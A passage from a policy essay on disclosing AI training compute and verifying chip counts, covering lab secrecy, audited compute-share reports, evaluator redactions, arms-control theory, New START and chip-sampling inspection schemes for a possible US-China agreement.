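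Know-how and compute are harder to separate than this argument suggests, because labs improve their know-how partly by running experiments, which use a lot of compute. If Anthropic's training runs were small because it had used far more compute to find efficient methods, a shortage of chips could slow the search for better methods too. Forecasters would need to know how much compute each lab uses for research as well as the size of its final runs. Publishing run sizes would still remove one of the largest unknowns, and labs could do it with one line per model.

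A reader of Ritchie's article objected that companies count FLOP differently, so the figures wouldn't be consistent. That is true, and the differences can be large. Counting the teacher of a distilled model can change a lab's total elevenfold, as in the earlier example. A lab would need to say what it had included, but it could do so in a sentence or two.

### What a rival could learn

A lab's best reason not to publish its training compute is that the figure, set beside its models' test scores, reveals its algorithmic efficiency. Suppose two labs release equally capable models, one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the other with 5 × 10^25. If both publish their totals, the more efficient lab learns only that it is ahead, while the other learns that it could match its current model with a quarter of the compute. The less efficient lab doesn't learn how to do this, but it knows that the search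 is worthwhile and which competitor's researchers to try to hire.

This objection is sound, but events in 2026 weakened it. Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, has already told them that it is possible to build frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish accepted that this hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the issue important enough to justify it. Exact totals would reveal more, but rivals already know part of the secret. A less efficient lab has a weaker claim to secrecy, because rivals would learn nothing worth copying from its figure. The figure might embarrass the lab in front of investors, but the public shouldn't care about that.

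Rivals may also be unable to use what they learn. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help only in large training runs. In one of his invented examples, a mixture of experts saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A small competitor that reads a large lab's figure might therefore pursue an efficiency gain it can't get at its own scale.

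The objection is strongest against the graph Raschka asked for, which plots loss against FLOP. Loss falls smoothly with compute, so the graph would show how much more efficient each generation of models was than the last, without the noise in ordinary test scores. A single total for pre-training and reinforcement learning shows much less, because a rival can't tell which stage was efficient.

### Rounding, ranges and delay

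Rounding a compute total to one significant figure protects almost nothing, because it changes the total by a third at most and a rival would still notice a fourfold gap. Rounding is more useful for hiding utilization from someone who already knows how many chips the lab used and for how many days.

A tenfold range, such as 10^25 to 10^26, hides more. In the example, the less efficient lab knows its own total of 2 × 10^26, so it would learn that its rival's saving was between twofold and twentyfold. If the two totals fell in the same range, it couldn't be sure that it was behind at all. Forecasters who used the range's logarithmic midpoint would be off by a factor of about three at most. At the historical pace of one doubling every six months, that is ten months of growth, compared with nearly two and a half years for a thirtyfold error.

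Delaying publication addresses the competitive harm more directly, because a rival that learns of a saving a year late has probably found its own by then. Several labs matched GPT-4 within about a year of its release. People who study long trends would lose little by waiting. But OpenAI's loss started falling faster in February 2026, and anyone trying to explain why would have to wait until 2027 for the relevant figures.

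A lab could publish a tenfold range for a model's compute at release and the total, to two significant figures, a year later. A legal requirement would be fairer than voluntary disclosure, because a lab that publishes alone informs its rivals and learns nothing in return. The requirement would still favor competitors that the law doesn't cover, including those in China.

### Audited shares of compute

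Pacing also requires knowing what a lab does with the rest of its compute. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", which are regular reports on how a company uses its compute, checked by a third-party auditor. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the audits would ideally have government support. He wants the results published but doesn't consider that essential, since an auditor could confirm privately that a lab was keeping to an agreed limit.

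Lifland mainly argues that delaying training runs isn't enough. While a lab waited for permission to start a run, its researchers could keep finding better algorithms, and progress would jump once the run was allowed. Another company or country could also steal the methods before the lab used them. Limiting research compute would slow the search for better algorithms too. The disclosure that most Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP to train strengthens this argument, because it means a lab can make a lot of progress without a very large run.

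Dean and Larsen worked out the details a week later. A company would log the chip-hours of every job with its owner, chip type and time. Research jobs would also have links to their code and data. Jobs that serve customers would record the model and the amount of text it processed, but not the conversation if the customer had a contract that forbids storing it. The company would then convert all chip types into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories, using both AI and human reviewers. The example they give looks like this:

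| Use of compute | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results later help train models | 2% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

These invented numbers resemble Anthropic's real ones. "Other research" is about 6% of all research in the example, the same as Anthropic's safety share in July. Serving customers takes 21%, somewhat below the 27% implied by Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026. In a second example, for a company that is pacing, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

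The way a lab converts between chip types can greatly change the share of compute it reports for each use. Suppose a lab serves customers with 100,000 H100s and does research on 100,000 GB200s, each worth 2.5 H100s. Customers get half of its compute if it counts chips, but 29% if it counts H100-equivalents. Dean and Larsen would therefore make each company publish its conversion ratios.

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves a model's abilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar view and think it much better to misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than to miss work that belongs there. They note that the simplest rule would count everything a lab does, but they prefer a narrower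 one so that a lab under a limit could still use its remaining compute for safety research and for customers, whose access spreads knowledge of what models can do. A lab with a narrower definition of capabilities research would report a larger safety share for the same work, so Anthropic's 6% isn't comparable with another lab's figure unless both use the same definition.

Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. Each would give the shares, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen in proportion to their compute, so that readers could judge whether the company had labeled them honestly. The reports would start as part of the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, but Dean and Larsen want to move them as soon as possible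 to somewhere with real liability, such as financial disclosures. This is sensible, because Anthropic's accounts already separate research from customer service and a company can't misstate its accounts without legal risk.

Rivals would learn little from shares this broad. The category for capabilities combines experiments with final runs, so it doesn't reveal the size of any one run. The sampled project descriptions are riskier, and two-week reports could show when a lab moved chips to research. Quarterly reports would hide more of that timing, but they would let a company go over a limit for weeks before anyone outside noticed.

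### What outside evaluators may publish

Auditors are less useful when they can't freely report what they find. In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. A month later, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

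The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the proposed safeguards included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Those measures address leaks but don't settle what goes into a public report. Another person told Reuters that information labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

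METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic let METR share its top-level conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

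METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. SB 53 requires something similar when a company redacts its own documents. But readers of METR's report can't weigh the evidence independently, and METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations. This makes the missing details matter more than usual, because another expert might have read them differently.

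A month after METR's report, Anthropic published its complete loss curve, including the three unreleased models. Outsiders can't tell whether that curve was among the evidence it had removed. But OpenAI had published its own curve in the meantime, and Anthropic then decided it could release information that labs normally guard closely. This suggests that what a lab considers too sensitive to publish depends partly on what its competitors have already revealed. Agreeing in advance on which figures evaluators may always publish, such as the share of compute going to each use, would leave less to each lab's judgment.

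## Chip counts in international agreements

US audits and disclosure laws cannot bind a lab in China. If American labs slowed down under verified limits, Chinese labs could catch up unless the Chinese government accepted limits too. Each government would then want proof that the other was complying.

So far the United States and China have mostly agreed to talk. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree*). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side had explained how this would work when Udinmwen (2026) reported it in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans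 in charge of military AI*. A limit on training would also need an explanation of how it would work, which would probably start with counting chips.

### Why inspections can make a state less safe

Weapons are expensive, so two rivals can often do better by agreeing to build fewer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why they seldom do, because a state could let inspectors in. But inspectors would also see things beyond what they came to check, which makes states reluctant to admit them.

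In their theory, a deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must detect cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay. It also must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal. If τ is the chance of detecting a violation, a deal is possible only when:

lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ τ ≤ highest τ that is safe for the inspected state

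Suppose a state gains 10 from cheating undetected and loses 15 if inspectors catch it. If τ is the chance of being caught, the state will comply only if 15τ is at least 10(1 − τ), so τ must be at least 40%. If inspections help an attacker only once they catch 60% of violations, any detection rate between 40% and 60% will work. If they help an attacker from 30% upward, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

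Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents on inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count because they took years to build in the open. They failed to limit aircraft because civilian factories could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the head of its navy put it.

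The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A sensor at one Soviet factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

Other scholars blame domestic politics for the shortage of treaties. Coe and Vaynman reply that hard-liners can block a treaty only because the monitoring that would satisfy them is usually too revealing to accept. They chose the three settings that their evidence comes from, but those settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

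### Totals, sites and workloads

How serious the problem is depends on how many places inspectors must visit and what other secrets they would find there. Chip totals, sites and workloads differ greatly in both respects.

A national chip total doesn't help an attacker choose a target, but it could be awkward to reveal. A low Chinese total would show how well export controls were working, and a high one would prompt questions about smuggling. A total also doesn't show how the chips are being used, and small errors in it matter. Epoch AI's figures imply that in late 2025 the United States had about 11 million H100-equivalents and China about 1.5 million. A count accurate to 1% could miss 110,000 American chips but only 15,000 Chinese ones. At 40% utilization, 32,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An American lab could therefore complete three such runs at once on uncounted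 chips, while a Chinese lab would need more than six months for one. China would have good reason to demand a registry of individual chips.

The largest data centers, like battleships, take a long time to build, and their construction is visible in satellite images. Two states could therefore limit gigawatt campuses without admitting any inspectors. Small sites are more like aircraft factories, which are harder to monitor from outside.

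Declaring every site would also give a rival a list of targets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) answer in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and shielding can reduce the risk. But missile silos are built to survive an attack, and Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers suggest that deterrence protects commercial buildings less well. Still, rivals already know where the biggest campuses are, so a state would reveal more by declaring small or military sites.

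Workloads are the hardest case. To confirm what a cluster is computing, an inspector may need the model's weights, code and data, which are a lab's most valuable secrets. The same building may also run work for banks, hospitals or an army. Baker and colleagues therefore treat declarations of who owns chips as much less sensitive than declarations of how they are used. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. AI chips are an extreme example, since the same chip can switch between military and civilian work within hours.

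### When knowing more makes a race worse

A figure that is safe to share could still change how recklessly a rival behaves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with a simple race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

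A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If both teams know both numbers, the leader's safety level can be only as high as its lead, 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If each team knows only its own number, its best choice is a safety level of half its capability, so the leader picks 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%.

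Now suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.4. With full knowledge, the leader sees that nobody can catch it and takes every precaution, so the risk is zero. With private knowledge it still picks 0.75, and the risk stays at 25%. Information helps when the gap is wide and hurts when it is narrow. Averaging over all possible pairs of capabilities with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these risks:

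| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The last row shows that openness can be safer than secrecy even in this model, if the rivals dislike each other less and capability matters less. Complete ignorance is safest in every case, but it isn't an option for labs that can measure an AI model's progress while they train it.

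The assumption that the best score always wins is doing a lot of the work here. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability:

chance that team 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, the lead is team 1's score minus team 2's, and m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at m = 6, but only 52% at m = 1. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, sharing information is riskier than keeping it private when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. When m is low, luck plays a large part, so neither side gains much by cutting corners, and learning that the race is close does less harm.

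Accurate information about a rival's capabilities can slow a race or start one. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and the Soviet Union had four. An accurate count would probably have slowed the rush. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 set off a race by showing that the two countries were close in space technology. These cases don't show how decisive a race to build advanced AI would be.

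The United States leads China about sevenfold in chips, so a confirmed total would more likely reassure the United States than alarm it. But capability also depends on training methods, and if China's were much more efficient than outsiders thought, the race could be close despite the gap in chips. Chip totals wouldn't reveal this, but publishing the sizes of training runs alongside test scores would.

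The calming effect also depends on both sides responding as the theory predicts. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner creates risk, but in practice the lab that finishes second still trains and uses its model. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races become more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that fear of falling behind helped drive unsafe choices. This suggests that a state may not relax when it learns how far behind it is.

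### What New START published and what it kept confidential

New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use. It also set rules for who could see which information, and negotiators could copy that approach for compute.

| Who could see it | Under New START | Nearest equivalent for compute |
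| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone | Each country's totals in the three limited categories | National total in H100-equivalents |
| The other government | Site coordinates and diagrams, and an identifier for each missile | Data-center sites and chip serial numbers |
| Visiting inspectors | The number of warheads on a missile they chose, with covers hiding the warheads' shape | Whether a chosen chip's records match its declared work |
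| Nobody on the other side | Warhead designs | Model weights and training methods |

Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, either government could publish both countries' totals, but neither could publish coordinates, site diagrams or identifiers unless both agreed. The two sides exchanged full data twice a year, sent each other more than 25,000 notices of changes, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. The last totals to cover both countries, from September 2022, were 1,420 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,549 for Russia.

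The confidential exchange proved fragile. The pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the transparency process a year after its February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, as *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts, and the United States stopped sending its own data in response. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Both countries could still count missile silos from space, but not the warheads inside each missile. Similarly, if an exchange of compute data broke down, each side could still watch the other's large data centers but would lose track of what was in them.

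### Checking a count without seeing the work

In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking training runs by sampling chips. Each chip would occasionally store a record of the model weights it held. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the lab would have to show which declared training run had produced each record. The inspectors could then repeat short stretches of that run to check the lab's account.

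Sampling makes this practical. If a fraction f of a country's chips took part in a hidden run, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a hidden run uses 32,000 of 1.5 million chips, or 2.1% of them, checking 140 chips at random would find it 95% of the time. This works only if inspectors have a complete list of chips and nobody has tampered with the records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building the list first, by giving each advanced chip an identifier, tracking who owns it and auditing owners at random. Chips are easier to track than nuclear equipment in one respect. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each type of sensitive nuclear good has 6 to 59.

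Baker and colleagues divide verification into four jobs. Inspectors must check that a lab did the work it declared, that the declared work was allowed, that known data centers weren't also doing undeclared work, and that no large clusters went undeclared. A cheater will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to catch, so if they have a 95% chance of catching a violation in three of these areas and 20% in the fourth, their chance of catching the cheater is about 20%.

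They identify six methods, each of which could in principle do all four jobs.

| Method | Readiness in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Security features inside chips that log their activity | Early versions exist, but hackers could probably defeat them, and insecure chips might need replacing |
| Devices that intercept data moving between chips | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
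| Sensors that compare power use with declared work | Needs new sensors and a small cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready, but depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Ready, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Already in use, but third parties can't easily check it |

The technical methods are the least ready, but they are designed to reveal little. With confidential computing, the lab supplies an encrypted model, the inspector supplies an encrypted test, and a program that both have approved returns only "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried this kind of evaluation with Anthropic, though Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. The United States and China would also have to trust the security features in each other's chips, such as those from Nvidia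 and Huawei.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world instead of attaching a device to every chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight earlier proposals for international agreements. Five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include cryptographic proof of how a lab trained a model.

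Governments could test some ways of verifying chip counts under existing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests checking a chip's location from its response time and asking buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had resold a chosen chip couldn't return it, and the inspector would learn nothing about what the buyer was computing.

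### The AI 2040 options

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, goes much further than the group's proposal for audited compute reports, discussed in the previous section. It recommends "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI without relying on trust. Each government would have to see how the other's compute was being used, and model weights would have to be safe from theft by states. The plan considers four levels of openness.

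| Option | Who would see the research | New large training runs | Share of algorithms that would leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Everyone, apart from weights, much of the training data and a few other secrets | Yes | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors from both countries inside a secure site, with redacted reports for others | Yes | about 47% |
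| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who live on site and can't send information out | Yes | about 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research would stop | No | No new ones to leak |

The leak figures are rough guesses, and the planners say they aren't security experts. The shutdown is the strictest option but would require the least disclosure. Idle chips run no workloads, so inspectors would need chip counts and site visits but no access to code.

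The planners prefer total research transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Scientists everywhere could check a lab's safety claims, not just a few officials advised by the lab's own staff. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since rivals would see each one immediately. For example, a lab might abandon research into models whose reasoning humans can't read if it could see that no competitor was working on them.

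To protect the weights, the plan would limit all data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second. A model with GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could still be sent out in about three weeks. But the plan would also copy all outgoing data to a public database, so a thief would have to buy most of the site's capacity for those weeks and disguise the weights as something else.

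A researcher at the AI evaluator METR argued for this openness in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, drawing on METR's experience of assessing risk inside AI companies. METR had to justify each question in advance and couldn't just ask a lab to describe its training process. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints. For months, only a handful of people at METR could discuss the answers.

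The same author calls total transparency "a very tall order" because it would destroy nearly all the value of the companies' intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. According to the plan, companies might also avoid research that could make them look bad if everyone could see the results.

The American lead is probably the biggest obstacle to total openness between the two countries, because the one with better methods would give away more. Filtered transparency is closer to what rivals have accepted before, though auditors who worked inside for months would still remember methods they had seen.

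### If strong models need fewer chips

These schemes assume that powerful models need a lot of chips. Belfield expected training runs to reach as much as 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents. He acknowledged that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or labs could spread training over many sites. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that algorithms are already improving significantly.

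The table shows the effect on inspections, assuming a hidden run of 90 days at 40% utilization in a country with 1.5 million chips.

| Training-run size | H100s needed | Share of the country's chips | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 2.1% | 140 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 0.21% | 1,400 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.021% | 14,000 |

Each tenfold saving in compute requires ten times as many checks. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months, so the methods don't cover the bottom row. A cluster of 320 H100s is 40 servers drawing about half a megawatt, which no satellite would detect. If the compute required falls by two-thirds a year, as the previous section assumes, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 10^24 after a little over four years.

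Chip counts would still be useful, because inventing better methods takes far more compute than using them. A hidden lab with 3,200 chips could copy a known method much more easily than it could discover one. This makes leaks more dangerous, which is a serious problem for total research transparency. Its proponents guess that it would give secret projects about two-thirds of the new algorithms, and they propose slowing the invention of new algorithms so that there are fewer to leak.

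Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed level of AI ability forever. They would use verification to monitor the newest and most capable models, giving governments time to prepare defenses before others can copy those models. If preparing defenses took too long, states could also limit chip production or expensive experiments, though this would seriously hinder useful work.

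*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a lab could also develop a forbidden method on a small secret cluster, then use it in a large run at a declared site. To catch this, inspectors would have to read the training code and look for methods they didn't recognize. As algorithms improve, inspectors therefore have to rely less on counting chips, which rivals can accept fairly easily, and more on reading each other's code, which exposes what both sides most want to hide.
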